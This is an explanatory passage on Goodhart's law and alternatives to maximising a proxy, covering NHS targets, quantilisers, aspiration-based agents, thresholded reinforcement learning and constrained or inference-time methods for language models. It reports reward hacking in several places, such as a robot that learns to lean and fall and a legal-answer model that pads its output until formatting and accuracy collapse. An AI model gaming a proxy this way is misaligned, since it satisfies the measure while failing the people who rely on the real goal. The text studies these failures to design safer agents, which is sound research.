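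Early changes lowered the four-hour target, so its history isn't a ratchet. The required share of patients was 98% in 2004 and 95% from 2010. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the NHS last reached 95% nationally in 2013–14, fell to 70.8% in 2022–23, and was at 74.9% in 2025–26. Since 2023, the NHS has set lower interim targets while keeping 95% as the formal standard. The Health Foundation, a charity, notes that hospitals missed the interim target of 76% for March 2024, after which a new government asked for 78% by March 2026. The latest aim is 85% by 2028–29. The interim targets were first cut to a level that seemed achievable, as Simon expected of aspiration levels, but then rose without any success to justify the increase.

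### Making thresholds harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes several ways to make a metric harder to exploit, along with their drawbacks. These are design advice that Manheim has not tested in an experiment.

The most obvious defence is to diversify by adding metrics for neglected parts of the goal. If a school's score covers only reading and arithmetic, adding even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, gives the school a reason to keep them. But designers then have to work out how people might game each new metric, and staff may no longer know what to concentrate on. Diversification also doesn't help if the same trick defeats every metric. Testing more subjects doesn't stop pupils from cheating in tests, and it takes more time away from lessons.

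Secrecy works because people can't aim at a metric they don't know about. If they understand the broader goal, they may pursue that instead. But secrets leak, and people can often guess the metric from who receives the rewards or what data they must supply. Secrecy also damages trust, and people who don't understand the goal may find the rewards arbitrary. Manheim thinks secrecy works best for metrics that designers use once and then replace, as with exam questions.

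Hiding the level of a threshold can increase the pressure on the metric. Suppose a department values passing at 100 and the seminars it gives up for each paper at 1. If it knows the threshold is 40, it publishes 40 papers. If it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 50, each paper in that range raises its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5, so it publishes 50. Its results no longer bunch at 40, but it gives up more seminars.

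Randomisation, Manheim's third method, can avoid this problem if chance decides which metric counts rather than how high the threshold is. Suppose a university announces thresholds for publications and teaching but checks only one, which it picks at random at the end of the year. A department that wants to be certain of passing has to reach both thresholds but has no reason to exceed either. The university also saves the cost of one measurement. However, people may see a lottery as unfair, and random weights won't match the real importance of each metric. Bevan and Hood recommend something similar for the health service, comparing it to speed cameras when drivers know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

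Designers can also wait until they have seen the results before choosing some of the weights or discarding a corrupted metric. People who know this may decide that gaming isn't worth the risk. But it also allows whoever makes these choices to favour their friends or justify a decision they had already made. Manheim suggests limiting this discretion to part of the metric and giving it to someone with no stake in the outcome. The delay also makes the reward less effective, since people learn too late what they should have done.

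Manheim lists satisficing as another remedy. Salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a set figure should steal less credit and pester customers less than those competing for the highest sales. One drawback is that people can become complacent once they reach the figure. Another arises when the threshold caps something that saves money. For example, regulators limit the hours that airline crews may work, and airlines then try to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Manheim thinks some crews may now work more than they did before the limit.

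All these methods keep the reward for passing and try to make it harder to exploit. Organisations can also drop the reward and use metrics only to find problems, for instance to identify struggling staff and ask those who do well to help them. Nobody then gains by just reaching a threshold, but the metric no longer motivates anyone directly. It also may not stay free of rewards for long. Manheim describes a phonics test for six-year-olds in England that began as a way to find children at risk of reading difficulties and soon became a way to grade their teachers and schools.

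## Choosing among acceptable options with quantilisers and aspiration sets

Many options may pass the thresholds, and the agent still has to pick one. As the example with three features showed, the agent may use the slack that thresholds leave on an unmeasured feature or on raising the measured ones further. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the rule for choosing among acceptable options.

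A quantiliser chooses at random from the best-scoring part of ordinary behaviour, which limits its expected harm. An agent with an aspiration set aims for a region of acceptable values and uses the remaining freedom to act cautiously.

### How a quantiliser chooses

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes them as a formal version of satisficing. A quantiliser needs a base distribution, a proxy and a number q between 0 and 1. It then follows three steps:

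1. Rank the options by their expected proxy score.
2. Go down the ranking until the options together make up a share q of the base distribution.
3. Pick one of these options at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If the share q ends partway through an option's probability, the quantiliser counts only the part that falls within q. With q = 1 it samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to options that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

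Suppose that departments ordinarily choose their plans for the year with the probabilities below, and that the proxy is the expected number of papers.

| Plan | Ordinary probability | Expected papers | Probability with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 70% | 38 | 0 |
| Hire a research assistant | 22% | 42 | 20% |
| Cancel half the seminars | 5% | 46 | 50% |
| Split each study into three articles | Just under 3% | 60 | 30% |
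| Buy fake papers | 1 in a million | 200 | 1 in 100,000 |

A quantiliser protects much better against rare harmful plans than against common bad habits. A maximiser buys fake papers every time, while the quantiliser almost never does and still raises the average from about 40 papers to about 49. But the quantiliser also cancels seminars or splits studies 80% of the time, because these practices raise the count and some ordinary departments already use them.

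### Why expected harm has a limit

Let D(a) be the base probability of option a, P(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks a, and c(a) the harm a does, which is never negative.

1. An option wholly inside the top share has P(a) = D(a)/q. One at the edge has less, and one below it has zero. So P(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option.
2. Since harm is never negative, P(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all options shows that the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

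If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance. The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't need to know which options are harmful. Whether a one-in-a-thousand risk is acceptable depends on how severe the disaster is and how often the agent chooses.

MIRI notes that quantilisation also achieves the highest average score of any rule that guarantees this limit on harm. If a rule made some option more than 1/q times as likely as usual, it would break the limit whenever that option was the only harmful one. To respect the limit for every possible kind of harm, a rule must therefore keep each option's probability P(a) at or below D(a)/q, where D(a) is its usual probability. The highest average score under that cap comes from giving the top-ranked option as much probability as the cap allows,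 then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantiliser does.

The same proof covers an agent with several thresholds, provided it draws from the passing options in proportion to their base probabilities. The share that passes replaces q. In the earlier comparison of sets of ten thresholds, the set that excluded only the worst 5% on each metric can raise expected harm by a factor of at most 1.7, while the set at the medians could raise it by a factor of up to 1,024.

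### A cap on every option

Taking the best of n draws also imposes a cap, because it makes no option more than n times as likely as usual. A comment on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this method as simpler than quantilising and almost as good. In the hiring example, where both methods have a cap of 10, the best of 10 applicants was slightly worse on average than a random applicant from the top tenth.

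Choosing the best of 26 applicants appeared to beat choosing from the top tenth at the same selection pressure, but that comparison measured pressure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages over outcomes. The best of 26 can make the most extreme applicants 26 times as likely, so it is better for average quality but worse if the main concern is a rare disaster.

The cap also blocks the policies that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso constructed for heavy-tailed rewards. Those policies make an extreme outcome far more likely with hardly any divergence. If the outcome ordinarily has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 can raise that probability to at most 10⁻¹².

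### A quantiliser with an unmentioned feature

In Neth's example, happiness and beauty share a budget, but only happiness has a metric. Suppose the base distribution makes every feasible state equally likely.

| Rule | Average happiness | Average beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| q = 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| q = 0.1 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| q = 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
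| Maximiser of happiness | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

True utility rises and then falls as q shrinks. None of the quantilisers in the table measures beauty, but they all beat the maximiser because ordinary states usually contain some beauty and a quantiliser keeps part of it. They all do worse than the earlier section's starting state (3, 3), which is worth 6. The base distribution is poor, since a random state often wastes much of the budget.

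Choosing q requires some idea of how harmful ordinary behaviour is. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the proxy plus an unmeasured part. If the unmeasured part is never positive and averages no worse than −k in the base distribution, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. If proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 1, this guarantee is 100 − 50q − 1/q. It is 49 for pure imitation (q = 1), peaks at about 86 near q = 0.14, and falls just below zero at q = 0.01. A designer who underestimates k will choose too small a q.

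### When the base distribution is not safe

A quantiliser limits harm only relative to ordinary actions, so the limit means little if those actions already do a lot of harm. MIRI reports that quantilisers do badly where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of all departments keep their seminars and publish little, which does 100 units of unmeasured good, while the other half drop their seminars and publish more, which does 100 units of unmeasured harm. Imitating ordinary departments does no net harm on average, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 always drops the seminars and does 100 units of harm.

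The limit still holds in this case, because the quantiliser only doubles the base distribution's expected harm of 50. But the quantiliser discards the benefits that made up for that harm under imitation.

Carey proved that when the proxy may leave out unlimited good and bad effects, only pure imitation has any performance guarantee. If the bad effects are limited but the good ones aren't, either imitation or maximising has the best guarantee. The quantiliser has the best guarantee only if the unmeasured benefits are limited. This restriction matters for Goodhart's law because when something unmeasured competes with the proxy for resources, a high proxy score goes with a low unmeasured value.

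### Choosing again and again

The limit also weakens when an agent quantilises each step separately. Suppose staff in ordinary departments work one weekend in ten, at random, and working weekends leads to more papers. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each week makes them work every weekend. Each choice multiplies the probability of a working weekend by 10, so ten choices multiply the probability of ten in a row by 10¹⁰, from one in 10 billion to certainty.

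If each weekend did separate harm, total harm would still rise by a factor of at most 10. The danger is harm that comes from the combination of weekends, such as exhaustion. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to decisions over many steps by assuming that the harms of different steps are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for that case.

Ranking whole ten-week plans restores the limit, because the probability of ten working weekends then rises to at most one in a billion. But two options a week make 1,024 plans over ten weeks and about 4.5 quadrillion over a year, which is too many to list. An agent can instead draw, for example, 10,000 yearly plans from the base distribution and pick at random from the best 1,000. This works only if it can draw whole plans and predict their results, and a smaller q needs more draws.

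### Tests against imitation and maximising

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks where the proxy was deliberately wrong. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points.

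Human demonstrators made between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts at each task. Carey ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained a program to imitate the highest-scoring fraction q. For comparison, one program imitated all the attempts and another learned to maximise the proxy.

The maximiser gamed the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers. The hopping robot, for instance, learned to lean forward and fall over. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee. The programs learned from a limited sample of attempts and copied them imperfectly, so they were only approximate quantilisers. These small tests support quantilising over maximising a bad proxy, but give no general reason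 to prefer it to copying people.

### Related methods for language models

Developers already use a method closely related to the quantiliser when they take the best of n answers from a language model. Such methods work at inference time, when the model produces its answers, and leave the model unchanged. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold for these methods as the point beyond which more optimisation lowers the true reward while the proxy and the divergence keep rising.

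The 2025 paper *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* measures a reward model's error on the answers that the base model ordinarily gives, and proves that inference-time methods need a base model that covers good answers. If a method makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model, the average squared error can grow by at most a factor of 1/q. At q = 0.01, an average squared error of 0.01 could therefore reach 1, which may be too large for the scores to be useful.

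Limiting the reward can also keep a model near its base. A common method multiplies the probability of each token by exp(r/β), where r is the token's reward and 1/β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and B, no token becomes more than exp(B/β) times as likely. When 1/β is 1.5, this limit is about 20 for B = 2 and about 1,800 for B = 5.

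*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested such caps at strengths from 0.5 to 2, using GPT-4 to compare 300 answers with those of the base model. At the lowest strength, reward hacking did not occur even without a cap. At higher strengths, a cap of 2 prevented it. But GPT-4's verdict is itself a proxy for quality, and the factors for individual tokens multiply over a long answer, as they did for the weekends.

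*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) changes the base distribution by adjusting its temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling. If one common answer has almost all the probability, this reduces a one-in-a-million answer to about one in a trillion, but it also makes rare good answers less likely. The paper also combines several reward models and calibrates their weights. In tests on mathematics and questions about images, the calibrated weights reduced reward hacking and preserved performance. All of these methods still need a reasonably safe base distribution.

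### Aspirations instead of objectives

A quantiliser still ranks options by a score in which higher is better. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig and hosted at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to avoid using such a score. Its agents receive an aspiration, which is a range in which certain quantities should fall, and a higher value within that range is no better than a lower one. In one of the project's examples, a system that manages the climate is told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

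*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects posts from a project that starts from four working hypotheses. The project assumes that no powerful agent should maximise any function of the state of the world, and that people should write such an agent's decision rule directly instead of letting training produce one. It also assumes that research should start with planning in a known environment, and that some safety rules can work without detailed knowledge of human values.

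SatisfIA argues that satisficing does not address Goodhart's law, because a satisficer still pursues an imperfect objective and only stops partway. Aiming for a range differs less from satisficing than this suggests, since a range is also defined on a metric and can also omit something important. Upper limits do help in the example with three features, though. If papers and teaching must each lie between 3 and 3.2, at least 11.6 of the 30 units of budget remain for the unmeasured feature z. The average z of a random acceptable state is then about 1.8, compared with 1.4 when there are only lower limits. Total utility is slightly lower, about 8.0 instead of 8.3, because the upper limits restrict the other two features.

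### Working out what is feasible

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024; slightly corrected in 2025) turned the idea into an algorithm. The agent moves through a finite number of states and never returns to one it has left. It knows the probability that each action leads to each next state and how every move changes each metric. It has to bring the expected total change in the metrics over the whole run into the aspiration set.

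An aspiration can link several metrics. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each on average. The aspiration set must be convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The agent first works out which expected totals it can still reach, going backwards from the end, where the total can no longer change. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states, the first with feasible totals from 2 to 10 and the second with feasible totals from 0 to 4. If the move itself adds nothing to the total, the action's feasible expected totals run from 1 to 7, the averages of the lower and upper ends. A state's feasibility set contains every expected total the agent can reach by choosing one action there or randomising among several.

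With several metrics, these sets can have complicated shapes, so Dima and colleagues use a simpler shape inside them, built from a few reference policies. A policy is a complete rule for acting, and each reference policy gives one point, its expected totals on the metrics. For one metric, the shape requires two policies, one that minimises the metric and one that maximises it. For two metrics it requires three, whose points form a triangle, and for d metrics it requires d + 1. The agent can reach any point inside the shape by mixing these policies, so it can meet any aspiration that overlaps the shape.

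The method therefore uses optimisation to find out what is possible, though its goal is not to maximise any metric. An aspiration at the edge of the feasible set still forces the agent to act like a maximiser, because only a maximising policy can reach it.

### A free action and a counteracting one

The agent keeps much of its freedom by mixing actions. Suppose it has one decision left and its expected total should be 6. It picks an action freely, for instance because the action seems safe, but this action is worth 8. It then looks for a counteracting action on the other side of the target and finds one worth 2. If it takes the free action with probability p, it needs

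8p + 2(1 − p) = 6,

so p = 2/3. It takes the free action two times in three and the counteracting action one time in three. If the free action had been worth 6, the agent would simply have taken it.

With d metrics, the agent considers one free action and up to d + 1 counteracting actions, each in the direction of a different reference policy. It calculates probabilities for these actions that make the free action as likely as possible while keeping the expected totals inside the aspiration set.

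Before the last step, each action has a range of feasible totals, and the agent needs an aspiration for whichever action it takes. It shifts its current aspiration into that action's range, narrowing the aspiration if necessary. Suppose the aspiration is 5 to 7, the free action can reach 8 to 11 and the counteracting action can reach 0 to 2. If the agent keeps the full width, it aims for 8 to 10 after the free action and 0 to 2 after the counteracting action, and can take the free action with probability 5/8. If it narrows the two aspirations to the points 8 and 2, it can raise that probability to 5/6.

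Shrinking the aspiration set gives the agent more freedom now and less later. If it takes the free action and must then average exactly 8, the lowest value still feasible, it has to minimise the metric from then on, which is another extreme policy. Dima and colleagues suggest shrinking the set gradually, which spreads the freedom over the whole run.

### From one state to the next

After acting, the agent sees which state it has reached and adjusts its aspiration again. Take the action with feasible totals from 1 to 7 and suppose the agent aims for 6, which is five-sixths of the way up that range. It aims for the same relative position in whichever state follows:

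- in the state with a range of 2 to 10, about 8.67
- in the state with a range of 0 to 4, about 3.33.

These average 6, so the original target still holds in expectation. The agent aims higher after good luck and lower after bad luck. An agent that aimed for 6 in every state would fail in the unlucky one, and an agent that tried to compensate for bad luck by aiming as high as possible would become a maximiser there.

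If the agent aims for an interval of 5 to 7 instead of a point, it moves the interval with its centre. In the lucky state, it aims for 7.67 to 9.67. In the unlucky state, the interval would extend past 4, so the agent shrinks it to between 2.67 and 4. Whatever results it gets within these two intervals, their average across the two states is still between 5 and 7.

A satisficer that starts with the aspiration "at least 6" accepts any value from 6 up to the feasible maximum. As the aspiration shifts and shrinks, it can lose its highest values, so the agent may move further from maximising over time.

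### A target met only on average

In the example with actions worth 8 and 2, the agent averages 6 but never gets 6. Being right only on average may be fine for the yearly cost of office supplies but not for a dose of medicine. The department that averaged 42 papers a year had the same problem, because it often missed its threshold of 40.

Dima and colleagues suggest using some of the agent's freedom to reduce the variance of the total, which is the expected square of the total minus the square of its expected value. Here the expected square is ⅔ × 64 + ⅓ × 4 = 44, so the variance is 44 − 36 = 8. If the agent could instead choose between actions worth 7 and 5 with equal probability, the average would still be 6 and the variance would fall to 1. A quick way to apply the criterion is for the agent to prefer actions whose aspirations are close to the current one. Calculating the variance over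 all the remaining steps is more thorough, but requires knowing how the agent will behave later.

A designer can also turn specific failures into metrics. If a metric equals 1 when a harmful event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of the event. The designer could then set an aspiration of 40 papers on average, with at most a 5% chance of falling below 30. This controls only the risks that someone has identified.

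### Safety criteria for the remaining choice

Dima and colleagues propose other ways to choose among the acceptable options, the first of which is to choose at random. They argue that "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". That depends on what most actions do. Arranging seminars at random may be harmless, but turning a steering wheel at random on a motorway is dangerous.

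One of their criteria is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent failed or tried to cause disorder. For each state, the agent works out the policy that would make the rest of the run as unpredictable as possible, then measures the resulting Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. If H(s, a) is this entropy after action a in state s, the potential of the state is

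H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)),

with the sum over all actions. A state with two actions, each leading to one certain ending, has a potential of log 2, or 0.69. A state with 100 such actions has 4.61. A cautious agent avoids moving into states like the latter, where it would have more power to disrupt things. But the measure counts possible futures without judging them. A state with only two endings, one of them a catastrophe, looks safer than a state with 100 harmless ones.

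A further criterion prefers actions close to a default policy, which might come from watching people do similar tasks. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure distance from that policy. The agent doesn't yet know how likely it will be to take an action, so it uses a rough figure, such as one in three when there is one metric. An action that people take a third of the time then adds nothing to the divergence, while one they take once in a thousand times adds 5.8 nats.

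This resembles a quantiliser's use of a base distribution, but it only makes unusual actions less attractive and doesn't cap their probability, so the quantiliser's limit on harm doesn't apply. The agent may need an unusual action to offset its free choice and keep the average on target.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these measures, since that would bring back the problems of maximising. Instead, the agent combines them into a penalty g for each action and chooses with probability proportional to exp(−βg). With β = 1 and two actions whose penalties differ by 1, it chooses the one with the lower penalty about 73% of the time. The penalty is another proxy, and with a large β the agent would almost always choose the action that minimises it.

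### Proofs and tests

Dima and colleagues proved that their agent's expected total falls within the aspiration set if it starts with suitable reference policies. The proof assumes that the agent's model of the environment is accurate. If the counteracting action worth 2 is really worth 4, the same mixture averages 6.67 instead of 6, and the agent couldn't detect the error using its model alone.

They had no proof of how long it takes to find the reference policies, so they tested this in simulation. Each random environment had ten steps, with two actions in each state and two possible results of each action, giving more than a million possible endings. They did 1,000 runs for each number of metrics from one to eight. With d metrics, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, so fewer than 17 with eight metrics. This suggests that extra metrics need not make the search impractical,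 at least in environments of this kind.

The paper also illustrates a ten-step run on a five-by-five grid with two metrics, in which the aspiration shrank smoothly to a point inside the original set. Dima and colleagues mention encouraging early results for a version that learns its reference policies for a single metric. But they did not give the agent a faulty proxy and measure the effect on the true objective, as Carey did with quantilisers, so they did not measure the agent's resistance to Goodhart's law.

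## Thresholds in reinforcement learning and language model training

The planning agent that Dima and colleagues designed has a model of its world before it acts. Most learning systems start without one. They try actions, receive rewards and adjust their policy so that rewarded actions become more common. This process is designed to maximise reward, so a developer who wants good enough results has to change the rewards, how the system compares them, or how to choose among its finished answers.

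Much of the research on these changes dates from before 2025 and uses small models or artificial environments. It is out of date as a guide to what current systems can do, but it still shows how each rule behaves.

### How training follows a reward

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each situation. After every attempt, it moves the estimate towards the result by a small fraction of the gap, called the learning rate. If the estimate is 10, the result is 12 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new estimate is 10.02. The agent then favours the action with the highest estimate.

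Language model training usually changes the probabilities of answers directly. In the method that *Better Call Reward* used, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives an advantage:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight answers pass a test worth one point. Each pass then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. With the usual penalty on divergence from the original model, training maximises

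average reward − β × divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

### Capping a value and comparing in order

Thresholded lexicographic ordering, which goes back to work by Gábor and colleagues in 1998, ranks the metrics by importance. The agent compares options on the first metric, capped at its threshold, and moves to the next metric if they tie. Raising the first metric above its threshold therefore gives an option no advantage.

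Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tested the rule in a small game. A trader flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg, the trader can take a safe indirect route, take a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or teleport, which takes no time but succeeds 85% of the time. The agent has to minimise travel time while completing at least 88% of trips. The table gives six of the nine possible plans.

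| Way out | Way back | Chance of success | Success capped at 0.88 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.00 | 0.88 | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.90 | 0.88 | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.90 | 0.88 | 14.5 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 0.85 | 0.85 | 12.0 |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 0.81 | 12.6 |
| Teleport | Teleport | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

Three plans tie on the capped value, and the fastest of them, which takes the direct route out and the indirect route back, ranks first. No weighted sum of success and time would choose this plan, because another plan scores higher whatever a completed trip is worth. The indirect route both ways scores higher if a trip is worth more than 75 units of time, and teleporting both ways scores higher if it is worth less than about 82.

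Ding and colleagues looked only for plans without randomness. An agent that could choose between plans at random, as Dima and colleagues' agent does, could take the indirect route both ways on 57% of trips and teleport both ways on the rest. It would also complete 88% of trips, in an average time of about 12.5.

The cap makes this a form of satisficing. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that learn from several rewards in strict order of priority, and proved that these algorithms converge to the best policy under that order. They also used them to impose safety constraints. But without a cap, an agent maximises the first reward and considers the second only to break ties, so the ordering offers no protection if the first reward is a faulty proxy.

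### Learning a threshold when outcomes are random

The rule picks the best plan from the table, but an agent that has to learn the game usually fails to find that plan. In the basic test by Ding and colleagues, one of 20 training runs ended with the best plan. Thirteen ended with the indirect route out and the direct route back, which succeeds as often as the best plan but takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5.

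The mistake begins on planet B:

1. An agent that has reached B has survived the first leg, so its record doesn't show the risk it took to get there.
2. The direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the threshold, and it is faster than the indirect route. The agent therefore takes it.
3. With the direct route home, only the indirect route out keeps the whole trip above 88%, so the agent learns to take that on planet A.

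The threshold allows 12% of all trips to fail. The best plan uses this allowance on the first leg, where the direct route saves 6.5 units of time, but the agent uses it on the second leg, where the direct route saves only 2.1.

Noise in the estimates causes a separate problem. Two of the 20 runs ended with a plan that teleports home and misses the threshold. With a learning rate of 0.01, an estimate of an 85% chance keeps varying, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, and exceeds 88% about 12% of the time. Whenever it does, teleporting seems to meet the threshold, and the agent chooses it because it takes no time.

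A maximiser loses little by confusing two options with similar estimates, because their values are also similar. An agent that uses a threshold can lose more, because options that are close on the first metric can differ greatly on the second. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) first reported this problem in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. When Ding and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate to zero, the estimates settled, but all 20 runs ended with the slow plan.

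Ding and colleagues then tried to correct the mistake itself, in one case by subtracting a point for each failed trip, which lowers the equivalent threshold to 0.76. An agent that reaches B by the direct route now has an expected score of −0.1 from the first leg. The direct route home adds 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold, while the indirect route adds 1, for a total of 0.9, which is above it. Half the runs found the best plan, and all 20 did when the learning rate fell to zero. But when they added a stop on the direct route, so that failure came one step later, none of the 20 runs at the ordinary learning rate found the best plan.

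Another remedy was to have the agent estimate what happens on trips that never reach B. If 90% of trips reach it, the indirect route home gives an overall success rate of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the direct route gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These estimates show that the direct route fails. Fifteen of 20 runs found the best plan, but the other five ended below the threshold. Ding and colleagues expect noise to be a bigger problem for neural networks, which add their own errors to the estimates.

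### Diminishing returns in place of a cut-off

Vamplew and colleagues used the same kind of ordering to limit side effects. Their agent receives a reward for its task and a separate metric of how much it has disturbed its surroundings. A score hidden from the agent measures what the designers actually want.

In one artificial world, an agent can reach its goal in six moves if it leaves doors open, eight if it closes them, or ten if it walks round them. The designers want the eight-move route. An agent that adds the penalties for moves and impact leaves the doors open, because the two extra moves needed to close them lose two points, while the impact of leaving them open loses only one. An agent that must keep impact within a threshold before it considers the number of moves closes them. However, a threshold can also stop an agent from doing anything useful during learning if every way of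 finishing the task seems to risk too much impact.

A concave utility function avoids the sudden cut-off by making each extra unit of a metric worth less than the one before. One such function scores a metric x as

- ln(x + 1) if x is above zero
- 1 − e⁻ˣ if x is zero or below

and adds up the scores. This is a soft maximin: it gives most weight to whichever metric is doing worst, without ignoring the others.

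Suppose a department scores papers and teaching so that zero means adequate. A plan that scores +10 on papers and −2 on teaching gets 2.4 − 6.4 = −4.0. A plan that scores +1 on papers and 0 on teaching gets 0.7, so it ranks higher, although a plain sum would favour the first plan by 8 to 1. A papers score of about +1,200 would still offset the bad teaching and bring the first plan level with the second. Using 1 − e⁻ˣ for gains as well as losses prevents this, since no metric can then add more than 1.

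By 2022, researchers had compared this function with lexicographic thresholds in four artificial worlds, with 100 repetitions each. One was the world with the doors, two involved carrying bottles that the agent might drop, and one involved moving a box without getting it stuck in a corner. The table gives the average hidden score during and after training.

| World | Concave, during | Threshold, during | Concave, after | Threshold, after |
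|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box | −10.3 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

The concave agent did better during training in three of the four worlds, which matters if mistakes made while learning do real harm. Rounding its scores into coarse steps removed the advantage in the world with breakable bottles, so the advantage probably came from the gradual signal. After training, the two agents did equally well in those three worlds. In the fourth, the concave agent usually pushed the box into the corner.

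Both methods depended on the scale of the metrics. When the researchers divided the impact scores by ten, the agent with a threshold began leaving doors open because the smaller scores now met the threshold, while the concave agent still closed them. When they multiplied the impact scores by ten, the concave agent learned to handle the box correctly. A designer who uses a concave function doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the choice of scale and zero point matters just as much. The impact metric measured the relevant harm in all four worlds, so these tests compare ways of combining metrics and don't show what happens to a feature that no metric measures.

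### Holding each reward within its useful range

To hold each reward near its proxy point, beyond which it stops helping, Moskovitz and colleagues used constrained training. In this kind of training, each reward has a weight that changes as the model learns. For a reward with a minimum level k and a current average V, the weight λ follows

λ ← max(0, λ + η(k − V)),

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while the reward is too low and falls once it is high enough. If k is an exact target instead of a minimum, the weight can also become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down.

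The method finds weights that a designer would otherwise have to guess. In the earlier example with happiness x, beauty y and a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, suppose the agent maximises happiness while keeping beauty at 3 or more. It ends with beauty at 3 and happiness at 3.58. The threshold therefore has the same effect as maximising x + ⅔y, which gives beauty two-thirds the weight of happiness.

This equivalence also means that a threshold on one metric leaves no slack if the agent maximises another. With a third, unmeasured feature z and a budget of 30, an agent that keeps y at 3 and maximises x ends at (x, y, z) = (4.39, 3, 0), for a total of 7.39. That is worse than the 7.72 from maximising x + y, and much worse than the 9.81 from stopping both x and y at 3 and putting the rest of the budget into z. Constrained training therefore leaves slack for unmeasured features only if every measured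 reward has a limit.

Moskovitz and colleagues found that the useful limits shift when rewards are correlated. To see why, suppose one reward is the sum of accuracy and length, another is the sum of politeness and length, and answers get worse once length exceeds 10.

- If the developer trains on the first reward alone, accuracy and length rise together. Length reaches 10 when the reward is 20.
- If the developer trains on both, length rises twice as fast as accuracy or politeness, because both rewards favour it. When length reaches 10, accuracy and politeness are only 5, so each reward is 15.

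A developer who tested the rewards separately would set both limits at 20. Training on both would then raise length to about 13, well past the point where it becomes harmful. Limits of 20 would be right if the two rewards had no trait in common.

A limit also has to be one that the system can reach. *Better Call Reward*, the 2026 experiment with legal questions, used a proxy that counted citations, legal terms and words, with each count capped at three standard deviations above the original model's average. The cap on length was about 308 words, but the model could write only 256 tokens, which is less than 308 words, so the cap never took effect. Answers grew until they filled the available space, and the line that should have stated yes or no often didn't fit. The share of properly formatted answers fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy from 50% to 7%.

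When the trained model did give an answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. The 66% is based on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. A cap of 150 words would have left room for the final line, though the proxy would still not have rewarded the model for writing it.

### Thresholds when the model answers

Developers can also apply thresholds without retraining the model. In 2025, Chehade and colleagues proposed a method that, while the model produces its answer, maximises one reward subject to thresholds on the others. The simplest way to apply this idea is to draw several answers, discard any that fall below a threshold, and return the remaining one that scores highest on the reward being maximised.

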